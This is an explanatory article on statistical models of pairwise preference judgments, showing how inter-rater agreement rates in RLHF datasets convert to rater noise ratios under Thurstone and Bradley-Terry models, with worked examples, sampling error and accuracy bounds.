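# Inferring Rater Noise from Preference Agreement Rates

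## Agreement rates, quality gaps and the two choice models

In a pairwise preference judgment, a rater reads a prompt and two responses to it from a language model, then picks the better response. Developers use these judgments to train and rank models, but raters often disagree. Suppose two raters work separately through the same long list of pairs, with no ties allowed, and pick the same response on 73% of them. If coin flips would have given 50% agreement, how noisy is each rater?

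The 73% agreement rate alone doesn't show how noisy the raters are. Even careful raters will often disagree about responses of nearly equal quality, and careless ones will often agree if one response in each pair is plainly bad. A statistical model of choice specifies exactly how the agreement rate $A$, the share of pairs on which two judgments pick the same response, depends on two hidden quantities. The quality gap $d$ is the difference in underlying quality between the two responses in a pair. The comparison noise $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random error in a rater's perception of that gap.

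Developers ask for comparisons mainly because judging is easier than writing. People can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, as Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training with human feedback. Comparisons also work for questions that have no correct answer, such as which poem is better. Developers typically use the choices to train a reward model, a network that learns to give preferred responses higher scores, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Leaderboards use the same kind of data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites Chatbot Arena, which has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons.

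Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred response is. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" for training. The choice models describe this binary label.

### Three rates that look alike

The invented 73% is an inter-rater agreement rate, meaning that two different people judge the same pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives a similar real figure. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them picked the same report 71.4% of the time on average. The paper also gives a Fleiss's kappa of 0.428. Kappa rescales agreement so that chance agreement is zero. When there are two options that win about equally often, it equals $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the agreement rate. The 71.4% and 0.428 are therefore equivalent, and the invented raters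 would have a kappa of 0.46.

Test-retest agreement compares one person's first and second judgments of the same pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an example from a study of whether users like a chatbot to draw on stored facts about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again, with their earlier answers hidden. They picked the same side on 51 of the 75, or 68.0%. The 72.8% in the paper's abstract, which is close to the invented figure, is instead how often a reward model correctly predicted which response users had strongly preferred.

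That 72.8% is a rate of agreement with a reference, which may be a known answer, a user's own label or a majority vote. A majority vote inflates a rater's agreement rate when it includes that rater's own vote. If three people choose by flipping coins, any two of them agree on 50% of pairs, but each matches the majority of the three on 75%, which is higher than the invented 73%.

Even without that artefact, the rates differ on the same data. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captions fitted its image better. Their majority vote matched the reference answer on every pair, while individual raters agreed with each other 95% of the time on average. The reference can also be a human when the judge is a machine. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an automated judge and human annotators picked the same winner in 88 to 93% of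 comparisons, excluding those that either side called a tie. These figures don't establish how often two of those annotators would agree with each other.

Confusing the rates leads to wrong conclusions. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels, and so takes its own model's 65.68% to be most of the way to the ceiling. But both raters' noise lowers their agreement with each other, while only one rater's noise lowers a perfect model's agreement with that rater. If two raters each pick the better response 80% of the time, independently, they are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A perfect model would agree with each of them on 80%. The ceiling is therefore higher than 71.4%, probably by a good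 margin, and the model has more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

### Thurstone's model

The older of the two choice models comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone noted that the same observer gives different answers when shown the same pair on successive occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes varies. A handwriting specimen, to use one of his examples, looks a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others.

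Applied to two responses with underlying qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the model works as follows. Each response evokes an impression equal to its quality plus a random error, $q_1 + e_1$ and $q_2 + e_2$, and the rater picks the response with the larger impression. Let response 1 be the better one, so that $d = q_1 - q_2$ is positive. The rater perceives a gap of $d + (e_1 - e_2)$ and chooses correctly whenever this sum is above zero. If the combined error $e_1 - e_2$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the choice probability, meaning the probability that the rater picks the better response, is

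$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one $\sigma$ gives 84.1%, and a gap of two $\sigma$ gives 97.7%.

The comparison noise $\sigma$ is built from the noise on each response. If the two impressions have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, then

$$\sigma^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2.$$

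The correlation is there because both impressions occur in the same head at the same moment. Thurstone pointed out that a generous mood lifts both specimens at once, which makes $r$ positive, while a contrast effect, where one fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, makes it negative. He then set out five cases with more and more simplification. In Case V, which most later work uses, $r$ is zero and both responses carry the same noise $s$, so the formula collapses to

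$$\sigma = s\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414\,s.$$

If a rater's errors in judging single responses have a standard deviation of one point, their errors in judging the gap between two responses have a standard deviation of 1.41 points. (One passage in the 1927 paper mistakenly gives 0.707 instead of 1.414, the value that follows from its own equations.) Thurstone wanted experimenters to test the equal-noise assumption before relying on it. The assumption may not hold for language model responses, because a long technical answer is presumably harder to judge than a one-line reply.

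In Case I, $\sigma$ measures the noise of one observer who judges the same pair many times. Case II applies the formula to a group in which each member judges once, and Thurstone used the model this way a year later in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. For a group, $\sigma$ includes stable differences of taste between people as well as each person's own inconsistency. Thurstone thought this acceptable "if the group is not split in some curious way".

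Sun and colleagues interpret the usual reward-modelling assumptions at the opposite extreme from Case I. They treat each annotator's choice as deterministic, so all the randomness comes from which annotator is assigned the pair. Taken literally, this implies test-retest agreement of 100%, far above the 68.0% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Sun and colleagues add, however, that the same formula follows from other sources of randomness.

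### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, after Bradley had come to the problem through taste tests. The model gives each item a positive "worth" $w$, and the probability of choosing item 1 over item 2 is item 1's share of the two items' total worth, $w_1/(w_1 + w_2)$. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used this formula for chess in the late 1920s, as Bradley (1982) acknowledged in *Paired Comparisons*.

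Taking logarithms turns worth into a quality scale like Thurstone's. With quality $q = \beta \log w$, the choice probability becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\beta}}.$$

Increasing the quality gap by the constant $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a correct choice by $e$, about 2.72.

This is again a model of a noisy perceived gap. The error now follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, and its standard deviation is

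$$\sigma = \frac{\pi\beta}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.81\,\beta.$$

So $\beta$ is not itself a standard deviation, and reading it as one understates the noise by almost half.

The logistic curve can also be derived from a model of individual impressions. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe an argument from the 1960s that treats an impression as a combination of many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, its error tends to a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is their maximum, the error typically tends to a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, and the difference between two independent Gumbel errors with the same scale $\beta$ is logistic. Each Gumbel error has a standard deviation of $\pi\beta/\sqrt{6}$, and the noise on the comparison is still $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise on one response, as in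 Thurstone's model.

Statisticians call the curve that maps the gap to a probability a link function. The table compares Thurstone's normal link with two versions of the logistic link, with the gap measured in units of Thurstone's $\sigma$.

| Gap | Normal | Logistic, equal standard deviation ($\beta = \sigma/1.814$) | Logistic, close fit ($\beta = \sigma/1.702$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
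| 1 | 84.1% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.57% | 99.40% |

At equal standard deviations, the two curves differ by at most 2.3 percentage points, with the largest difference at a gap of 0.683 standard deviations, according to *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* (2026). Widening the logistic curve slightly, by using the factor 1.702 in place of 1.814, keeps the difference below 0.95 points everywhere, a bound that *Robust Approximate Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Barker Dynamics* (2024) takes from earlier work. This is why textbooks offer two conversion factors, the larger for matching the noise and the smaller for matching the probabilities. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), for instance, derives about 1.8 from the variances and 1.7 from another argument.

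The two models differ mainly in the tails. At a gap of three standard deviations, Thurstone's model predicts that the rater picks the worse response about 1.3 times in a thousand, and the equal-variance logistic predicts about 4.3 times. At four standard deviations, the logistic error rate is about 22 times the normal one. Detecting this difference would take thousands of judgments on pairs with such large gaps, and in ordinary use the choice of model makes little visible difference. Bradley reported "very similar results" from the two models and cited a comparison on typewriter carbon papers. Hamilton and colleagues also describe the fitted models as usually very similar. The logistic formula is easier to compute, which partly explains its popularity.

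The choice of link function affects noise estimates more than it affects fitted probabilities. Suppose a rater picks the better response 75% of the time. The gap is 0.67 standard deviations of the noise under the normal link and 0.61 under the logistic link, so the noise ratio, $\sigma^2/d^2$, is 2.2 under the normal link and 2.7 under the logistic. These ratios differ by about a quarter, even though the two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph, so any estimate of rater noise should be reported with its link function.

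### Only the ratio of gap to noise is recoverable

In both formulas, $d$ appears only divided by the noise. Multiplying both the gap and the noise by ten therefore leaves every choice probability and agreement rate unchanged, since $\Phi(10d/(10\sigma)) = \Phi(d/\sigma)$. No number of comparisons can distinguish a rater with small errors on a compressed quality scale from one with large errors on a stretched scale.

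Every user of these models therefore has to fix the unit by convention. Thurstone took the noise on one specimen as the unit and placed the zero point arbitrarily, since adding a constant to every quality leaves the gaps unchanged. Bradley and Terry made the worths sum to one. In reward modelling the convention is $\beta = 1$, with the noise constant absorbed into the scores, as Sun and colleagues note. A reward difference of 2 then measures a quality gap only relative to the noise. The gap is $2\beta$, which a rater gets right 88% of the time.

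Agreement rates also cannot determine the noise on a single response. Impressions with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 give $\sigma = 1$, as do independent impressions with a standard deviation of 0.71. In *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment*, Tsai says it is well known that different versions of Thurstone's model can describe the same comparison data.

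An agreement rate thus depends partly on the pairs being compared. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* reports 95% agreement and attributes it partly to the many pairs whose reference ratings were far apart. The same eight people would presumably have agreed less on closer pairs without becoming any noisier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked as "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". This difference fits the same pattern, but the two groups had only 46 and 29 pairs, so it could easily be due to chance.

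If a rater judged one pair a few hundred times, the frequency of each choice would give $p$ for that pair, and with it the ratio $d/\sigma$. Thurstone assumed this kind of repetition for his single observer, but preference data for language models rarely has it. Sun and colleagues describe one comparison per response as normal. It is far easier to collect a second judgment on each of many pairs, which yields an agreement rate like the invented 73%. Converting that rate into a noise level in quality points would still require knowing the size of the gaps from another source.

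## Converting one agreement rate when every pair has the same gap

If every pair in the list has the same quality gap $d$, the agreement rate alone determines the noise ratio. In real datasets the gap varies from pair to pair, which changes the answer, but the equal-gap case needs only basic algebra and shows where most errors come from. Suppose also that the two raters are equally noisy and their errors are independent. Each rater then picks the better response with the same probability $p$ on every pair.

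The raters agree if both pick the better response, which has probability $p^2$, or if both pick the worse one, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. So

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives $2A - 1 = (2p-1)^2$, and taking the square root gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The quantity under the root is the two-option kappa from the previous section, so a published kappa can be used instead of $A$ when both options win about equally often. The equation also has a solution with a minus sign in front of the root, which describes raters who usually prefer the worse response. Two raters who are right 16% of the time agree exactly as often as two who are right 84% of the time. Only the choice model rules out this second solution, because it requires $p$ to be above one half whenever $d$ is positive.

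The second step inverts the link function. Under Thurstone's model $d/\sigma = \Phi^{-1}(p)$. Under Bradley-Terry $d/\beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and since $\sigma = \pi\beta/\sqrt{3}$, the noise ratio is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2} = \frac{\pi^2/3}{\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2}.$$

For the invented 73%, $2A - 1$ is 0.46, its square root is 0.678, and $p$ is 0.839. Thurstone's model gives $d/\sigma = 0.99$ and a noise ratio of 1.02, so a rater's typical error is about as large as the gap being judged. Bradley-Terry gives $d/\beta = 1.65$ and a noise ratio of 1.21.

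*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a difference in reward as the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. A well-fitted reward model would therefore score the better response in each of these pairs 1.65 higher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) converts such scores to Elo, the rating scale used in chess, at about 174 points per unit, which makes the difference about 287 Elo points.

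All these ratios are for the noise on a comparison. In Thurstone's Case V, the noise on a single response has half that variance, so under the normal link its variance is 0.51 of the squared gap and its standard deviation is 0.71 of the gap. The corresponding variance ratio under the logistic link is 0.60. Anyone who quotes a noise ratio should say which noise it refers to, because the factor of two changes the ratio more than the choice of link does.

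### Mistaking agreement for accuracy

Two raters who each err on 16.1% of pairs disagree on 27%, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them errs. Skipping the first step and putting the 73% agreement rate straight into the link function treats it as each rater's accuracy, which makes the noise ratio too high. The normal link then gives 2.66, about 2.6 times the correct value, and the logistic link gives 3.33 instead of 1.21.

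The reverse mistake is possible in simulations. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that replaces human annotators with language models, adds noise by flipping 25% of the simulated labels, so 25% is an error rate. If two annotators would otherwise agree, independent flips at this rate make them agree on 62.5% of pairs. Getting them to agree on 73% would require flipping only 16%. In the experiment that tested the 25% figure, *AlpacaFarm* chose it because it was the smallest flip rate tried that produced overoptimization, where a model keeps gaining reward while its real win rate falls. The figure was not derived from human agreement.

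Flipping every label with the same probability amounts to assuming that every pair has the same gap, since an annotator then mislabels an obvious difference as often as a subtle one. Sun and colleagues instead simulate annotators whose chance of labeling a pair correctly is a logistic function of the reward gap, so most errors fall on close pairs.

The conversion also gives a ceiling for models trained on the expert judgments of research reports. The experts' 71.4% agreement gives $p = 82.7\%$, which is the ceiling if all gaps are equal. If the gaps vary, the ceiling is between 71.4% and 82.7%.

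*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) found in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, especially when the annotators are noisy and apply different underlying rules. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in practice when their largest preference model, trained to predict crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the company's researchers slightly more than the crowdworkers did. Training on many noisy labels can average out individual labelers' errors.

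A perfect reward model can match a labeler more often than labelers match each other. In an InstructGPT test that split the labelers into groups, training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a perfect model would have matched a labeler on up to 83.6% of pairs. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups 72.4% of the time, which is close to the agreement rate but up to 11.2 points below a perfect model's rate.

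### Published agreement rates

The formula applies only to agreement rates where both raters chose between two options. Published rates often come from other setups, and it can be hard to find out which.

The early papers on training language models with human feedback are fairly clear about how they measured agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons between summaries in the training data and 73% in the main evaluations. When measuring labelers' agreement with researchers, they excluded comparisons on which either party was indifferent. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate held-out group. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time and could mark ties, but they don't explain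 how the rates count ties. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. Their dataset has no ties, and they dropped comparisons on which the crowdworker chose the weakest available preference.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time when asked which response was more helpful and 66.53% when asked which was safer, but only 61.65% when asked for one overall preference.

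More recent rates are mostly lower. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) asked 288 people which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive, with no ties allowed. Any two people picked the same argument 56.0% of the time. (The 72.0% in the same paper is how often a language model matched the human majority.) *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, had three annotators pick a winner between responses. The three pairs of annotators agreed 61.2%, 49.1% and 62.6% of the time, a mean of 57.6%.

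de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. They write that their annotators "align 59% of the time", but the sentence leaves open whether the annotators align with each other or with the original labels. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, is 0.25. The two positions won about equally often, so this implies agreement of about 62.5%, which is the safer number to convert.

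In Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, two annotators judged each of 720 pairs and could answer "no preference", which they did 20% of the time. They gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, and on 81% they either gave the same answer or at least one had no preference. Neither figure can be used directly in the formula. Together with the 20%, however, they imply that both annotators chose a response on about 69% of pairs and chose the same one on about 50% of all pairs. Agreement was therefore about 72% among the pairs where both chose a response.

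The table converts these rates as if every pair had the same gap. Ratios are rounded to one decimal place, which is more precise than some of the samples justify.

| Rate | Raters and ties | $A$ | $p$ | Noise ratio, normal | Noise ratio, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Two people, no ties | 73% | 83.9% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Two labelers, indifference excluded in the researcher comparison | 72% | 83.2% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
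| Ouyang and colleagues, training labelers | Two labelers, tie rule not given | 72.6% | 83.6% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, held-out labelers | Two labelers, tie rule not given | 77.3% | 86.9% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker, no ties, weakest preferences dropped | 63% | 75.5% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | Two crowdworkers, tie rule not given | 69.0% | 80.8% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
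| *Safe RLHF*, safety | Two crowdworkers, tie rule not given | 66.5% | 78.7% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Two crowdworkers, tie rule not given | 61.7% | 74.1% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two annotators, undecided pairs removed by arithmetic | about 72% | 83% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| de Langis and colleagues | Two participants, no ties, rate derived from alpha | 62.5% | 75.0% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
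| *AttuneBench* | Two annotators, binary winner, mean of three pairings | 57.6% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Bamberger and colleagues | Two participants, forced choice | 56.0% | 67.3% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The ratios run from about 0.8 to 5 under the normal link, a much wider spread than that of the agreement rates. They depend on the gap between the items as well as on the raters' noise, so the table doesn't rank raters by how careful they are. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a human. Their noise ratio under the normal link falls from 1.8 on the hardest to 0.7 on the easiest, and the obvious explanation is that the easiest pairs had larger gaps. Bamberger and colleagues' participants may likewise have been ordinary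 judges comparing arguments of about equal quality, since one method had generated all of them on a single topic.

Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons that the researchers discussed with each other. That figure can't be used in the conversion, because the two judgments are no longer independent after discussion.

Bai and colleagues' 63% measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, which violates a different assumption, that both raters are equally accurate. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the equation becomes $2A - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$, and one agreement rate isn't enough to determine both. The $p$ in the table therefore lies between the researchers' accuracy and the crowdworkers'. Some of the models compared in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) give each annotator a separate precision, under either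 link function, but estimating it requires the individual choices.

Stiennon and colleagues also provide a rough check on the formula. On training comparisons with enough shared labels, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If labelers agree with each other on 72% of pairs, the formula puts each at $p = 0.832$, and the majority of three is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or 92.5%. A researcher who agrees with a single labeler 72% of the time must also be right on 83.2% of pairs, and so should agree with the majority on 78%. The observed 77% is close, and slightly lower, as expected if gaps vary, because extra votes help little on pairs where everyone is guessing. The check is weak because an error of a point or two in any of the rates would hide a real discrepancy.

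Several well-known kinds of agreement rate don't belong in the table. In Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, raters picked the best of four samples, and an author matched a labeler 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. That is above the 25% expected from guessing among four samples, but the two-option formula can't convert it because it is below the 50% expected from guessing between two.

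*SocialArena* (2026) gave its three annotators four labels, including ties. All three chose the same label on 39.2% of samples and exactly two did on 52.5%, so an average pair matched on $39.2 + 52.5/3$, or 56.7%. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 56.0% for persuasiveness, because random choices among four labels would match only 25% of the time. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a different set of four labels for comparisons that were supposed to have a decidable answer, and the same arithmetic gives 78.3%.

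Filtering can also mislead, because it can raise measured agreement without making the annotators any less noisy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) forced annotators to choose but reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements about the strength of a preference more than small ones and has no fixed relation to $A$. The kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels and 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying annotations, pairs with widely spread answers and pairs whose average was near zero.

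### Sampling error

An agreement rate $A$ measured on a finite number of pairs is an estimate. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a preference share $p$ estimated from $m$ independent labels as $p(1-p)/m$. The same formula applies to agreement, with each pair as one trial, so the standard error of $A$ over $n$ independent pairs is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. At 73% agreement, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points with 100 pairs and 1.4 points with 1,000.

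The conversion then magnifies the error, far more so at low agreement rates. The slope of $p$ with respect to $A$ is $1/(2\sqrt{2A-1})$, which grows without limit as $A$ approaches one half. The noise ratio is even steeper. Under the normal link, it is roughly $0.64/(2A-1)$ when $A$ is close to one half. One percentage point of agreement changes the ratio by about 0.06 at 73% agreement and by about 0.9 at 56%. At 51% the ratio is about 31, and one more point would halve it, while one less would make it infinite.

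The next table shows invented samples with 95% intervals, calculated by converting the two ends of the interval for $A$.

| Observed agreement | Pairs | Interval for $A$ | Noise ratio, normal | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 100 | 64.3% to 81.7% | 1.02 | 0.62 to 1.88 |
| 73% | 1,000 | 70.2% to 75.8% | 1.02 | 0.87 to 1.21 |
| 56% | 100 | 46.3% to 65.7% | 4.97 | 1.67 to no upper limit |
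| 56% | 1,000 | 52.9% to 59.1% | 4.97 | 3.2 to 10.6 |

With 100 pairs, a 73% agreement rate is compatible with a noise variance anywhere from well below the squared gap to nearly twice it. With 1,000 pairs the estimate is decent, and the choice of link function matters about as much as sampling error, since the logistic ratio of 1.21 is at the edge of the interval. At 56% agreement, it takes about 260 pairs to put the lower end of the interval above one half, and even 1,000 pairs leave a threefold range. Bai and colleagues' 63% comes from about 320 samples, so the normal-link ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.8. They also suspected that this subsample was poor, because their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

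An observed agreement rate can fall below 50%, as it did for one of *AttuneBench*'s three pairings. At that pairing's rate of 49.1%, the quantity under the square root is negative, so the formula has no solution. Two very noisy raters could produce such a rate by chance, and so could two people with somewhat opposed tastes. Either way, the rate supports only a lower bound on the noise ratio for that pairing. The other two pairings convert to noise ratios of 2.5 and 2.2 under the normal link, so the 3.8 in the table, which comes from the mean of all three rates, doesn't describe any of the pairings.

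These intervals are too narrow when the pairs aren't independent. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues note that comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 separate pairs. In Bamberger and colleagues' study, 288 participants each judged 10 pairs from a pool of 50. Those 2,880 judgments average nearly 58 per pair, which is enough to measure agreement on those 50 pairs closely. But for estimating agreement on arguments in general, the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 2,880.

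## When quality gaps vary from pair to pair

A real list of comparisons contains both easy and hard pairs. A rater might pick the better response 98% of the time when the other is plainly wrong, and 52% of the time when the two differ only in wording. The equal-gap formula, which turned the hypothetical 73% into a noise ratio of 1.02, uses a single probability for every pair.

The algebra behind it still works one pair at a time: twice the chance of agreement on a pair, minus one, is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is now the choice probability for that pair. Averaging over the whole list gives

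$$2A - 1 = E\left[(2p-1)^2\right],$$

where $E$ stands for the average over pairs. Call $2p-1$ the rater's margin on a pair. It is 0 when the rater is guessing and 1 when the rater never errs. At 73% agreement the average squared margin is 0.46, and the agreement rate reveals nothing else about how the margins are distributed.

The raters' errors only have to be independent within each pair. Across the whole list, the errors are correlated because both raters tend to err on the same hard pairs, and the identity already accounts for this correlation.

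### Normally distributed gaps

Converting the average squared margin to a noise ratio requires an assumption about how the gaps are distributed. The most convenient choice is a normal distribution. The two responses in each pair are put in random order, and the gap is the quality of the first minus the quality of the second. The gaps then centre on zero, and the gap spread $\tau$ is their standard deviation.

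Under Thurstone's model, two raters who judge a pair with gap $D$ perceive $D + e_1$ and $D + e_2$, where each error has variance $\sigma^2$. Both perceptions contain $D$, so across pairs they have the correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The raters agree whenever their two perceptions have the same sign. For two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, MathWorld's *Bivariate Normal Distribution* gives the probability that both are positive as $1/4 + \arcsin(\rho)/(2\pi)$. Two negative values are equally likely, so

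$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Solving for $\rho$ gives $\rho = \sin(\pi(A - \tfrac{1}{2}))$, and the noise ratio is $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = (1-\rho)/\rho$. For the hypothetical 73% agreement rate, $\rho$ is 0.66 and the noise ratio is 0.51, so the standard deviation of the noise is 0.72 times that of the quality gaps. The logistic link has no formula this simple, but numerical integration gives a ratio of about 0.57.

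Accuracy follows from the same argument, with the true gap taking the place of one rater's perception. The correlation between the gap and a single perception is $\sqrt{\rho}$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \sqrt{\rho}}{\pi},$$

which is 80.2% for the invented raters.

Both formulas also appear in *Psychometric Tests*, where Baker (2026) derives them for psychological tests that rank people. There, $\rho$ is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in ability. One formula gives the chance that two equally reliable tests rank two random people the same way, and the other gives the chance that one test ranks them correctly. Baker mentions a common rule of thumb that a standard estimate of reliability should be at least 0.7. The invented raters' perceptions have a reliability just below that, and raters at exactly 0.7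 would agree on 74.7% of pairs.

The ratio of 0.51 is only half the equal-gap ratio because agreement rises more slowly as gaps grow. Agreement is close to 50% on pairs with almost no gap, and enormous gaps can't fully offset this because agreement on any pair can't exceed 100%. If the noise variance were still 1.02 times the average squared gap, normally distributed gaps would produce only 66.5% agreement, so the noise has to be lower for agreement to reach 73%.

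The ratio is also smaller partly because it compares the noise with $\tau$, the root-mean-square gap, which is dominated by large gaps. The median gap is $0.67\tau$, slightly smaller than the noise of $0.72\tau$. So on a pair with a median gap, a rater's typical error is still about as large as the gap, as in the equal-gap case.

The equal-gap and normal-gap ratios differ by a factor of two only when agreement is near 73%. At 56% agreement, the equal-gap ratio is 5.0 and the normal-gap ratio is 4.3, a small difference given how imprecise either estimate would be. At 95%, the ratios are 0.26 and 0.012, which differ by a factor of about 21.

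### Certainty and ties

The normal distribution of gaps is an assumption, and very different lists of gaps can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose the raters never err on 46% of the pairs, and the two responses in each of the other pairs are exactly equal in quality. The raters then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, so the agreement rate is again $46\% + 27\% = 73\%$. The noise here can be arbitrarily small, because any noise at all makes a rater's choice between equal responses random.

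At the other extreme, equal gaps give the highest noise ratio that a given agreement rate allows, because spreading the gaps out while holding their average square fixed always lowers agreement under either link function. The invented 73% agreement rate is therefore compatible with any noise ratio from just above zero to 1.02 under the normal link, or to 1.21 under the logistic.

How much better raters would reduce disagreement depends on how the quality gaps are distributed. If clearer instructions halved each rater's noise, agreement would rise from 73% to about 95% with equal gaps, and to about 85% with normally distributed gaps. It would stay at 73% if the list contained only ties and pairs on which raters already always agree.

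In statisticians' guessing models of agreement, a judge either knows the right classification or picks at random. One version assumes that every judge gets the textbook cases right and guesses on the rest. The share of textbook cases is then $2A - 1$, or 46% for the invented raters. Another version assumes that each judge knows the answer to every case with the same probability, independently of the other judge. That probability is $\sqrt{2A-1}$, or 68%, and adding half of the remaining 32% for lucky guesses gives an accuracy of 84%, as in the equal-gap case. Guessing models assume that one answer is definitely right, which suits a psychiatric diagnosis better than a choice between two decent essays. But both versions can produce the same agreement rate, so that rate alone can't determine whether the judges find the same cases hard.

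More judgments per pair can help, but a third rater doesn't. The chance that three raters are unanimous on a pair is $(1 + 3(2p-1)^2)/4$, which again depends only on the squared margin. Three raters with 73% pairwise agreement will therefore be unanimous on 59.5% of pairs however the gaps vary. With five raters, the chance also depends on the fourth power of the margin, so unanimity ranges from 41.6% if all gaps are equal to 49.4% if some pairs are certain and the rest are ties.

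*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, has five votes per pair. It reports that an average of 74.1% of the panel sided with the majority, and that a hypothetical model that is right whenever at least four designers agree and guesses otherwise would score 2.6 points higher. Together, these figures imply that any two designers agreed on about 57.5% of pairs and that all five agreed on about 17%. At that level of pairwise agreement, all five would be expected to agree on 16% of pairs if the quality gaps were equal, 17% if they were normally distributed, and 20% if every pair were either an obvious case or a tie. The designers' votes look more like a continuous spread of gaps than a split between obvious cases and ties, but confirming differences this small would take a lot of pairs.

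### Bounds on accuracy

The agreement rate limits each rater's accuracy even without any information about the gaps. Accuracy is the average of $p$, which is one half plus half the average margin. A margin lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it never makes it larger, and the average margin must be at least the average squared margin, $2A - 1$. The average of any set of numbers also can't exceed the square root of the average of their squares, so the average margin is at most $\sqrt{2A-1}$. Converting both limits to accuracy gives

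$$A \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

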